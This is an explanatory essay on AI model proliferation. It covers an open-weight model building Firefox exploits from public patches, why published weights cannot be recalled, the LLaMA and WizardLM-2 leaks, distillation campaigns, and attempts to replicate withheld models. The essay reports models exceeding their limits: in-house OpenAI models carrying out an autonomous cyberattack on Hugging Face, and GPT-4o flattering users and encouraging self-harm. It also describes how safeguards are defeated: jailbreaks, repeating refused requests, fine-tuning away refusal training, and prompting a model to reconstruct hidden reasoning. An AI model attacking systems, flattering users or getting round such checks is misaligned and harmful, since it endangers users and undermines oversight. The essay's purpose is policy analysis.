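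Attackers can also learn from a patch that a flaw exists and, by comparing the old code with the new, roughly where it is. The Americans who removed a sentence from the Smyth Report had the same problem, because anyone with both editions could see what was missing. For decades, skilled hackers have used patches to work out attacks on people who haven't installed them, and AI is making this easier.

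In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether an AI model could turn a security fix into a working attack before users could install the fix. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes its code openly, so a fix can appear in the public code before the company sends it to users. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found such fixes and turned them into working attacks on six successive releases of Firefox. A specially made web page could have stolen files, including saved passwords, from anyone who opened it in one of these releases, even if they clicked on nothing.

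The researchers wanted to imitate an attacker with modest skill. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that they gave the model simple tools and whatever information was public on the day of each release, and told it to look for fixes that users did not yet have. The model then worked without further help for up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

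That price excludes much of the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or about $17,000 per release, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. But as with the scanning of the PGP book, an attacker would not have to repeat most of that work for the next release.

The six successes are also not fully independent. Firefox has several layers of protection, and the attacks on the most recent releases needed both the flaw that the fix had revealed and a second one that Mozilla did not yet know about. The researchers reported the second flaw, and Mozilla repaired it in Firefox 159, released on 27 October. The researchers expect this repair to make similar attacks harder. They also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser in the same way and failed, although they think a better model or better instructions might succeed.

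Neither Z.ai nor any other company that ran the model for the researchers refused a request or blocked the work. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal could have said the same. If a company had cut the researchers off, they could have downloaded the weights and run the model themselves.

Mozilla can't stop publishing fixes, since users need them, but it can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to send to users. This would be a change for an open-source project, where outsiders expect to check new code as programmers write it. Firefox and Chrome already send out updates every week, which may be too slow if an attack takes less than two days to build. Keeping code secret gives companies only some protection, because AI models are getting better at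 reconstructing readable code from a finished program. Anthropic's closed model Mythos has already done this with Windows patches.

Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side will gain more overall, but their experiment suggests that putting off updates is riskier for users than it used to be.

### Cobalt Strike

Patching makes a leaked tool less useful but does not take it away from anyone who has it. Since 2023, a group of companies and police forces has tried something closer to a recall with Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security staff use to test their own networks by attacking them. Criminals have used pirated copies for more than a decade, often to prepare ransomware attacks.

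A pirated copy of Cobalt Strike on someone's laptop is hard to find, but criminals need to run the software on a server connected to the internet to control the computers they have broken into, and investigators can detect many of these servers. In 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, a health-sector security group and Fortra, the company that owns Cobalt Strike, to disrupt servers running illegal copies. An international police operation took place in June 2024, after more than two and a half years of preparation. It identified 690 instances of the software in 27 countries and took down 593 of them within a week, according to Britain's National Crime Agency.

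Fortra's *Update stopping cybercriminals from abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorized copies of the software that investigators saw in use fell by 80% in the two years to March 2025. By then, illegal servers in the United States stayed online for less than a week on average after investigators found them. Fortra has an interest in reporting success, and it can count only the copies that someone detects. Recorded Future, which tracks hacking infrastructure, reports in its *2025 Year in Review* that Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of the attack-testing tools it detected that year, although its share was falling.

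Spamhaus' more recent *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) also shows a large decline, from 3,451 Cobalt Strike servers controlling hacked computers in the second half of 2025 to 1,110 in the first half of 2026. Some of this may reflect a general lull, since the total for all malicious software fell by 30%, but the Cobalt Strike count fell by 68%. Spamhaus does not know whether enforcement caused the drop or criminals changed their methods for other reasons.

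Many of them may have moved to Sliver, a similar open-source program. Its count rose from 1,904 to 3,008 over the same period, which offset nearly half of Cobalt Strike's decline. Fortra could go to court because the criminals were using its product without a license. Sliver's developers license theirs to everyone, so seizing servers used to misuse it would require different legal grounds.

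## Why published AI model weights cannot be recalled

Someone with an AI model's weights can run the model on an offline computer, whereas a criminal using a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike needs a server that investigators can find. The model's developer may never find out who has a copy or what they are using it for.

### From download to private use

Most developers who publish weights put them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In July 2025 it hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models, according to Özcan and colleagues. Once someone downloads a model, they can upload it elsewhere or share it through BitTorrent, where people send each other pieces of a file directly, and then there is no central copy to delete.

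People also compress the weights. Developers often store each one in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 65 billion weights takes up about 130 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to one of 16 levels reduces it to four bits and the file to about 33 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of quality. A model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

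Users can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This takes far less compute than the original training because most of the training is already done. They can then publish the result under a new name, and other people can fine-tune that. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights. These tests could help a developer recognize published descendants, but not a copy on a private server.

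### What the developer gives up

The table shows what becomes of the four powers that, according to AISI, developers lose when they publish a model's weights.

| Power | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can check requests and answers for misuse | The developer sees only what passes through its own service |
| Banning users | It can close an account | It can forbid a use in the license, but has to find the offender |
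| Updating safeguards | A fix reaches every user at once | It can publish a safer version, but users can keep the old one |
| Withdrawal | It can switch the model off | It can delete its own copy |

License terms have been a weak substitute for these powers. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the license prohibited.

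In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, because it cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads at more than 3 million a month. Even if people kept only one in a million of those downloads, a single month would leave at least three copies.

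Closed models can also help criminals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from Google and xAI. These are prompts that get around a model's refusals on almost any subject. But Google and xAI can block a jailbreak once they know about it.

### The LLaMA leak

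In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that they beat GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model of 2020, on all 20 tasks in a comparison. Meta offered the weights only to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, who had to apply individually and accept a noncommercial license.

About a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. It said some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its approach still balanced responsibility and openness.

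Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked both sites to remove them. On 20 March it sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the models (Meta, 2023). GitHub acted against the whole network of 403 repositories copied from llama-dl. A recall can achieve this much when one cooperative host holds all the copies, but the people sharing LLaMA over BitTorrent had no such host.

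By then other programmers were already building on LLaMA. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that ran compressed versions of LLaMA on a laptop. Three days later Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. In April researchers at Microsoft and Peking University released WizardLM, which OSAI Index's *WizardLM* lists as also derived from the smallest LLaMA. University and corporate researchers could apply to Meta for the weights, so the leak doesn't account for all of this work. But it let hobbyists take part, and they would have had trouble getting approval.

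Meta soon gave up on restricting access. In July 2023 it published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, under a license that let most companies use them commercially.

### Microsoft's attempt to withdraw WizardLM-2

In April 2024, a year after WizardLM, its developers at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, then tried to take it back by deleting it within hours. In a social media apology that Android Authority reproduced, the team wrote that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which Microsoft required before any release. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, a Microsoft safety board normally checks whether a model will do things like create violent or disturbing content.

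According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people downloaded the model in the few hours it was available and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI was already offering the model as an online service when Microsoft withdrew it, and kept it running. It also published the results of its own toxicity test in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

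Meta could complain that copies of LLaMA were unauthorized because the license restricted who could use it. Microsoft could not make that complaint about WizardLM-2 because it had released the model under the Apache license, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the work. Microsoft could still withhold only a third version, with 70 billion weights, which it had announced but not yet uploaded.

Nobody has shown that the withdrawn model was unusually dangerous. The team had missed a test rather than failed one, and the model was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, which the French company Mistral had already published. The harm from the failed recall was therefore probably small. But a developer that found a serious danger a few hours after release would face the same problem.

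### What open models can do now

LLaMA and WizardLM-2 are now mainly of historical interest, and the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that an open-weight DeepSeek model from December 2025 could have won a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In AISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that nobody was defending. AISI thinks the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The later GLM 5.3 produced the Firefox attacks that Ament and colleagues paid for.

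Some models with published weights have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web reports that when the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, the model refused none of them. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the requests a few times.

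### Why refusal training is easy to undo

Refusal training, which uses examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, is easy to undo because it changes a model's behavior without removing much of the knowledge in its weights. The model gets most of that knowledge earlier, during the long first stage of training, called pretraining.

Anyone with the weights can train the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, using examples of requests followed by answers. Casper and colleagues report that this has consistently undone state-of-the-art refusal training, and attempts to make models "unlearn" a subject, within dozens of steps, each of which is one round of adjustments to the weights. Some researchers have designed safeguards to resist such tampering and report that they survive thousands of steps, but when other teams attack those safeguards, the best have lasted only several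 hundred.

Users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning had this effect, and standard evaluations often did not detect it. Many people also disable safeguards on purpose, and have published thousands of text models modified this way. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

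A developer can supply a separate filter with its model to catch harmful requests or answers. This helps a company that wants to run the model responsibly, but anyone else can leave the filter switched off.

### Safeguards that might last

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the training text. It used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents, which a small AI model then checked. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

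The filtered models contained much less knowledge about biological threats than ordinary models but performed as well on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on text about those threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes) of this training, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

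Casper and O'Brien worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the later survey of open problems, which describes the filtering method's limits. The filter also removed many harmless documents. A model that had never learned about a biological threat could still answer questions about it if given a textbook or scientific paper, which an attacker can often supply through a search tool. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle may be finding suitable text to train on, though nobody knows how much that would hinder an attacker.

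Filtering seems to work when developers remove a whole field of science, but less well for narrow topics or general behavior such as toxicity. Hacking is particularly awkward to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Even so, Alibaba and Tencent have announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their most advanced models, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has already done so with one of its models.

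Results from 2026 are encouraging but come from stand-ins for the real problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model was about as weak in medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 7,000 times less compute. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made all but the smallest models worse at tasks involving viruses without harming their performance on other tasks. The effect was stronger in larger models, which are usually the most worrying. The paper still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

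### Testing the worst case

If safeguards may not last, a developer can estimate how dangerous its model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text.

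The modified model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the level the company classed as high risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The margin was sometimes small. Zhang points out that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The researchers were also limited to the methods and data available in 2025, while anyone who downloaded the model then can try better ones now. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

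DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, published a release policy in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It can publish a model that is weaker than the strongest open one, but a model that matches or beats it needs further analysis and approval. If a model reaches the level of the best models anywhere, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. Testers must also try every candidate without the safeguards that DeepSeek applies on its own service, since people who download the weights won't have them.

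The policy disappeared from DeepSeek's website the next day, but other people had saved copies, as 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports.

OpenAI and DeepSeek both ask, among other things, how much a new model would add to what people can already download. This is sensible because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is available. But every release permanently raises the standard of comparison for the next. A series of small, individually defensible releases could therefore end with an open model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start. DeepSeek's policy partly guards against this by also measuring stronger models against fixed red lines, as long as the company doesn't move those lines.

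### What openness is good for

Many people want open-weight models because nobody can take them back. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched off its models for everyone in June 2026 because of US export controls. A company that had built its business on an open-weight model and ran it on its own servers would have kept working.

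A hospital can use an open-weight model on patient records without sending them to another company, which may be the only way it can use AI on those records.

Researchers benefit too, because they can examine an open model's weights directly instead of only reading its answers. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best then available. *Deep Ignorance* also depended on attacking a model by changing its weights. If only developers could do this work, the public would have to trust their claims about their own products.

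The economic benefits are harder to quantify. Özcan and colleagues found few studies specifically on open-weight models, but they cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier, and a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

Open models can also help defenders. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.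 The Hugging Face case does not settle the matter, because a company that hosts AI models is much better placed than most victims to use one for defense.

### How permanent is a release?

Copies of a published model are effectively permanent, but access to the model can still shrink. The largest models are difficult to run. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up roughly 500 gigabytes even at four bits each. Just holding them in memory takes at least seven specialized chips with 80 gigabytes each, which few people own. Most users therefore reach such a model through a company that runs it.

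Companies that host a model can stop offering it. Casper and colleagues accept that this makes the model much less accessible, even though nobody can reliably prevent people from using existing copies. Most casual users would switch to something else. A criminal group with money could rent general-purpose servers and load the weights itself, and the servers' owner might not know what the group was running. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

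Storing a model is much easier than running it. Five hundred gigabytes of weights fit on a cheap portable drive, so someone who can't afford to run a model today can keep it until computing gets cheaper. A shortage of chips therefore only delays access.

Users also move on to newer models. In July 2025, half of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But old models can remain popular for years. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, still had millions of downloads a month in 2025, although almost any newer model is more capable.

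This turnover reduces some dangers more than others. A model that is good at finding flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as people fix those flaws, much as EternalBlue did. Instructions for growing a virus don't become less useful in the same way. If an open model can ever give a novice enough help to grow one, it will still be able to after everyone else has moved on to a newer model.

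## How withheld AI models were reproduced

Keeping a model's weights private prevents outsiders from copying them, but not from training a similar model. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's full weights for nine months and has never published those of GPT-3 or o1, but other developers matched all three models.

| OpenAI model | Announced | What outsiders had | Comparable model from another developer | Interval |
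|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | A paper and much smaller versions | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | A detailed paper, then access through a service | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months |
| | | | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
| o1 | September 2024 | Test scores, a brief description and access through a service | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

### GPT-2

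GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and could write several plausible paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because people might misuse it. It also withheld the training code and the full dataset, according to EFF, a digital rights group. OpenAI published a paper and a version with 124 million weights, then larger versions in May and August. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

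By June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had trained a model the same size as OpenAI's withheld GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) describes about 200 hours of work, €600 to €800 in cloud bills and a large amount of free computing from Google. OpenAI's paper did not give all of the training settings, so Leahy had to guess some of them.

Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to, but he changed his mind. OpenAI helped him establish that his model was much worse than GPT-2. His *Addendum* (2019) compares the two on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. His model scored 44 to GPT-2's 19 on one standard test, and 109 to GPT-2's 9 on another. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so he blamed differences in his training setup, which he thought he could easily fix.

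Two master's students at Brown University did better in August, though they had no experience with language models either. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another group. They rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as OpenAI had done, and guessed how to clean it. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 then and would cost much less now. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests, and they put the weights online.

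OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* mentions conversations with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some developers had withheld their own large models, but OpenGPT-2 made withholding them less useful. When OpenAI published the full weights in November, its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could build such models anyway. GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous, so the episode is better evidence about how long withholding lasts than about whether it prevents harm.

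### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, which made it too large for students with borrowed computers to reproduce. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, examines nine models to find out who caught up with GPT-3 and how. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta took 23 months to complete the first deliberate replication, OPT-175B, and offered its weights to researchers who applied. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy had helped to found, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but only reached 20 billion weights.

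Cottier concludes that the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3 was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. He estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent $6 million on OPT-175B. Meta had better chips, and by then developers had released free software for training large models. Data was comparatively cheap, and most of the important ideas were in published papers.

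Money could partly make up for inexperience. Cottier thinks a team with a compute budget of about $10 million would have needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them, because it could afford some mistakes. With $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories could have succeeded. These are rough estimates from a small number of cases, but he was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind had come from an AI company with more than $10 million or a partnership that included such a company.

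### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 averaged 74% on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, compared with 12% for an earlier model. OpenAI attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning, in which training software rewards a model for good answers. The company showed that scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer, but it did not describe the algorithm, the data or the size of the model.

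OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that the company did not want rivals to train their models on that reasoning.

Four months later DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of how it had trained them. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe starting with a model that the company had already trained and giving it questions whose answers a program could check. The model produced 16 answers to each question. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for following the required format. The software then gave each answer a score called its advantage:

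advantage = (reward − average reward for the 16 answers) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Leaving aside the reward for format, if four of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct answer therefore counts for more on a hard question than on an easy one. If the 16 answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

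This training raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team had to solve several problems that OpenAI's announcement had not covered. For instance, they avoided using another neural network to grade the reasoning because the model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Their first version also mixed Chinese and English, so they added more training stages to produce R1, which scored 79.8%.

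DeepSeek's work took longer than the four months between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and the release of R1. Its researchers had published R1's main algorithm in February 2024, seven months before the announcement. They also started from a strong model that had cost about $6 million to train. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that turning that model into R1 cost another $294,000.

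### How the knowledge spread

GPT-3 is the best evidence that showing a model works helps others reproduce it. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data to build such a model, but Cottier thinks they hadn't done so mainly because they didn't realize how useful it would be. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models. He estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have taken about six months to make a similar discovery, with a range of one to 18 months. The o1 announcement presumably encouraged rivals too, but DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning.

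The role of papers and shared tools is easier to trace, because followers usually report what they used. Grover's code saved the Brown students much of the work, and several teams trained models like GPT-3 with free software that splits training across many chips. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of datasets, tools and smaller models makes the large model easier to build. DeepSeek's paper helped other developers in the same way. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025.

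People who change jobs take tacit knowledge with them. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, including several who had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic, which soon trained its own large models. Less of this knowledge seems to move from the United States to China. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power.

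There is little public evidence that stolen weights or research secrets helped developers reproduce withheld models. Cottier set aside leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered by 2022. A successful theft might go unnoticed, but anyone who had stolen the weights would not have needed to train a new model. Theft of notes on training methods is harder to rule out.

### Distillation

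Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original technical sense, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word, but online services often return only text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that developers now usually collect a stronger model's answers and train their own model to predict them.

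A developer writes many prompts on a subject, sends them to the teacher model, discards poor answers and fine-tunes the student model on the rest. The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers or write new problems for it. Companies often do this with their own models. For example, DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller reasoning models, which it also published.

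Distilling a competitor's model is more controversial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

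Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers. A single request might look harmless, but Anthropic found tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at a narrow set of abilities. It says it linked the accounts to the companies through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

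According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. This could partly get around a developer's decision to hide a model's chain of thought, although the reconstructed reasoning might differ from the original. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

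Other American developers made similar reports that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had found ways around its access restrictions. Google described attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models.

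Anthropic's post contains no reply from the three companies. DeepSeek answered an earlier accusation in 2025 by telling the reviewers of its R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In that paper, Guo and colleagues add that they did not deliberately put OpenAI's outputs into the base model's training data, but that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A service can't prevent such accidental distillation once its users have posted the answers online.

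DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check its denial directly. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that its method probably worked well enough without reasoning from OpenAI's models. That supports DeepSeek's account of R1, but it is little evidence of what the company may have done with Claude afterward.

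Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations in a longer debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Critics point out that American companies trained their own models on material taken from the internet without asking. If Anthropic's allegations are true, the use of fake accounts is harder to defend than distillation itself.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports restricting chip sales to them, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from leading models can efficiently get a new reasoning model started, but denies that it is the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some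 Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would only be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent laboratories more than big technology companies that have plenty of their own data.

If the three companies' 16 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total about 80 billion tokens, or about 0.5% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained R1's base model. Distillation on this scale could not have replaced pretraining. But the later stages of training need far less data. DeepSeek used only thousands of examples to prepare its model for the reinforcement learning that produced R1, so even 150,000 well-chosen exchanges might have been useful.

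Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a particular distillation campaign improved a model. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the companies could do. Distillation probably explains some of the speed of the catch-up, but R1's published method and the attempts to reproduce it suggest that distillation is unlikely to explain most of that speed.

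Blocking access to closed models would also be less effective than it once was. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are strong enough to serve as teachers. No provider can cut off access to these models, and they may be easier to distill because developers can modify them.

### What a refusal keeps from the student

A model trained on another model's outputs can learn little about tasks that the other model's service blocks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is a reason Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but much less well at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced offensive hacking, so a dataset built from Claude's answers would contain few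 examples of it.

If this explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities to other models. But the gap could have other causes, such as Moonshot's decision to limit the hacking ability of at least one model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, a task that no safeguard blocks. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on that test, which is about as far behind as they were in hacking.

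Developers can also train a model in some skills without copying another model's answers. A program can check whether an attack on a practice target succeeded, just as it can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so developers can use reinforcement learning for hacking too. This takes more compute and effort than copying good answers, but safeguards on another developer's service can't prevent it.

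### Are followers slowing down?

Closed models should become harder to reproduce as leading laboratories publish less. In 2022, Cottier estimated a 70% chance that they would do so, and OpenAI's announcement of o1 two years later left out most of what someone trying to reproduce it would want to know. Large training runs also require tacit skill, as Leahy discovered on a small scale, and a company that stops publishing keeps more of that skill to itself.

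Even so, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show a clear slowdown. A slowdown would lengthen the capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. A one-month difference is too small to establish a trend.

The Decoder reports that AISI estimated the lag in hacking at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and at four to seven months in a later analysis. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. The two organizations use different tests, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the lag has grown.

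Secrecy at the leading American companies may matter less when other developers, including DeepSeek, publish their methods. The need for tacit skill is also a bigger obstacle for newcomers than for companies that have already trained several large models. But followers may still depend on the leaders for new ideas. Epoch AI notes that scaling laws and reasoning models came from companies with a lot of compute, and sees no reason to expect laboratories with less compute to innovate faster.

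The measured lag can also understate how far behind followers are, because it is usually counted from when a closed model becomes public. DeepMind trained Gopher in 2020 but did not reveal it until December 2021. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published about nine months earlier, and that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for about four months. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks the delays probably slowed their followers significantly, since outsiders couldn't learn from results they didn't know about.

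## How fast the cost of a given AI capability falls

Compute was the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3, so the cost of training a comparable model helps protect one that is withheld. That protection weakens over time because matching a given level of capability gets cheaper every year, even though training the best model gets more expensive.

Training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Spending has risen too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though some of that money pays for serving customers.

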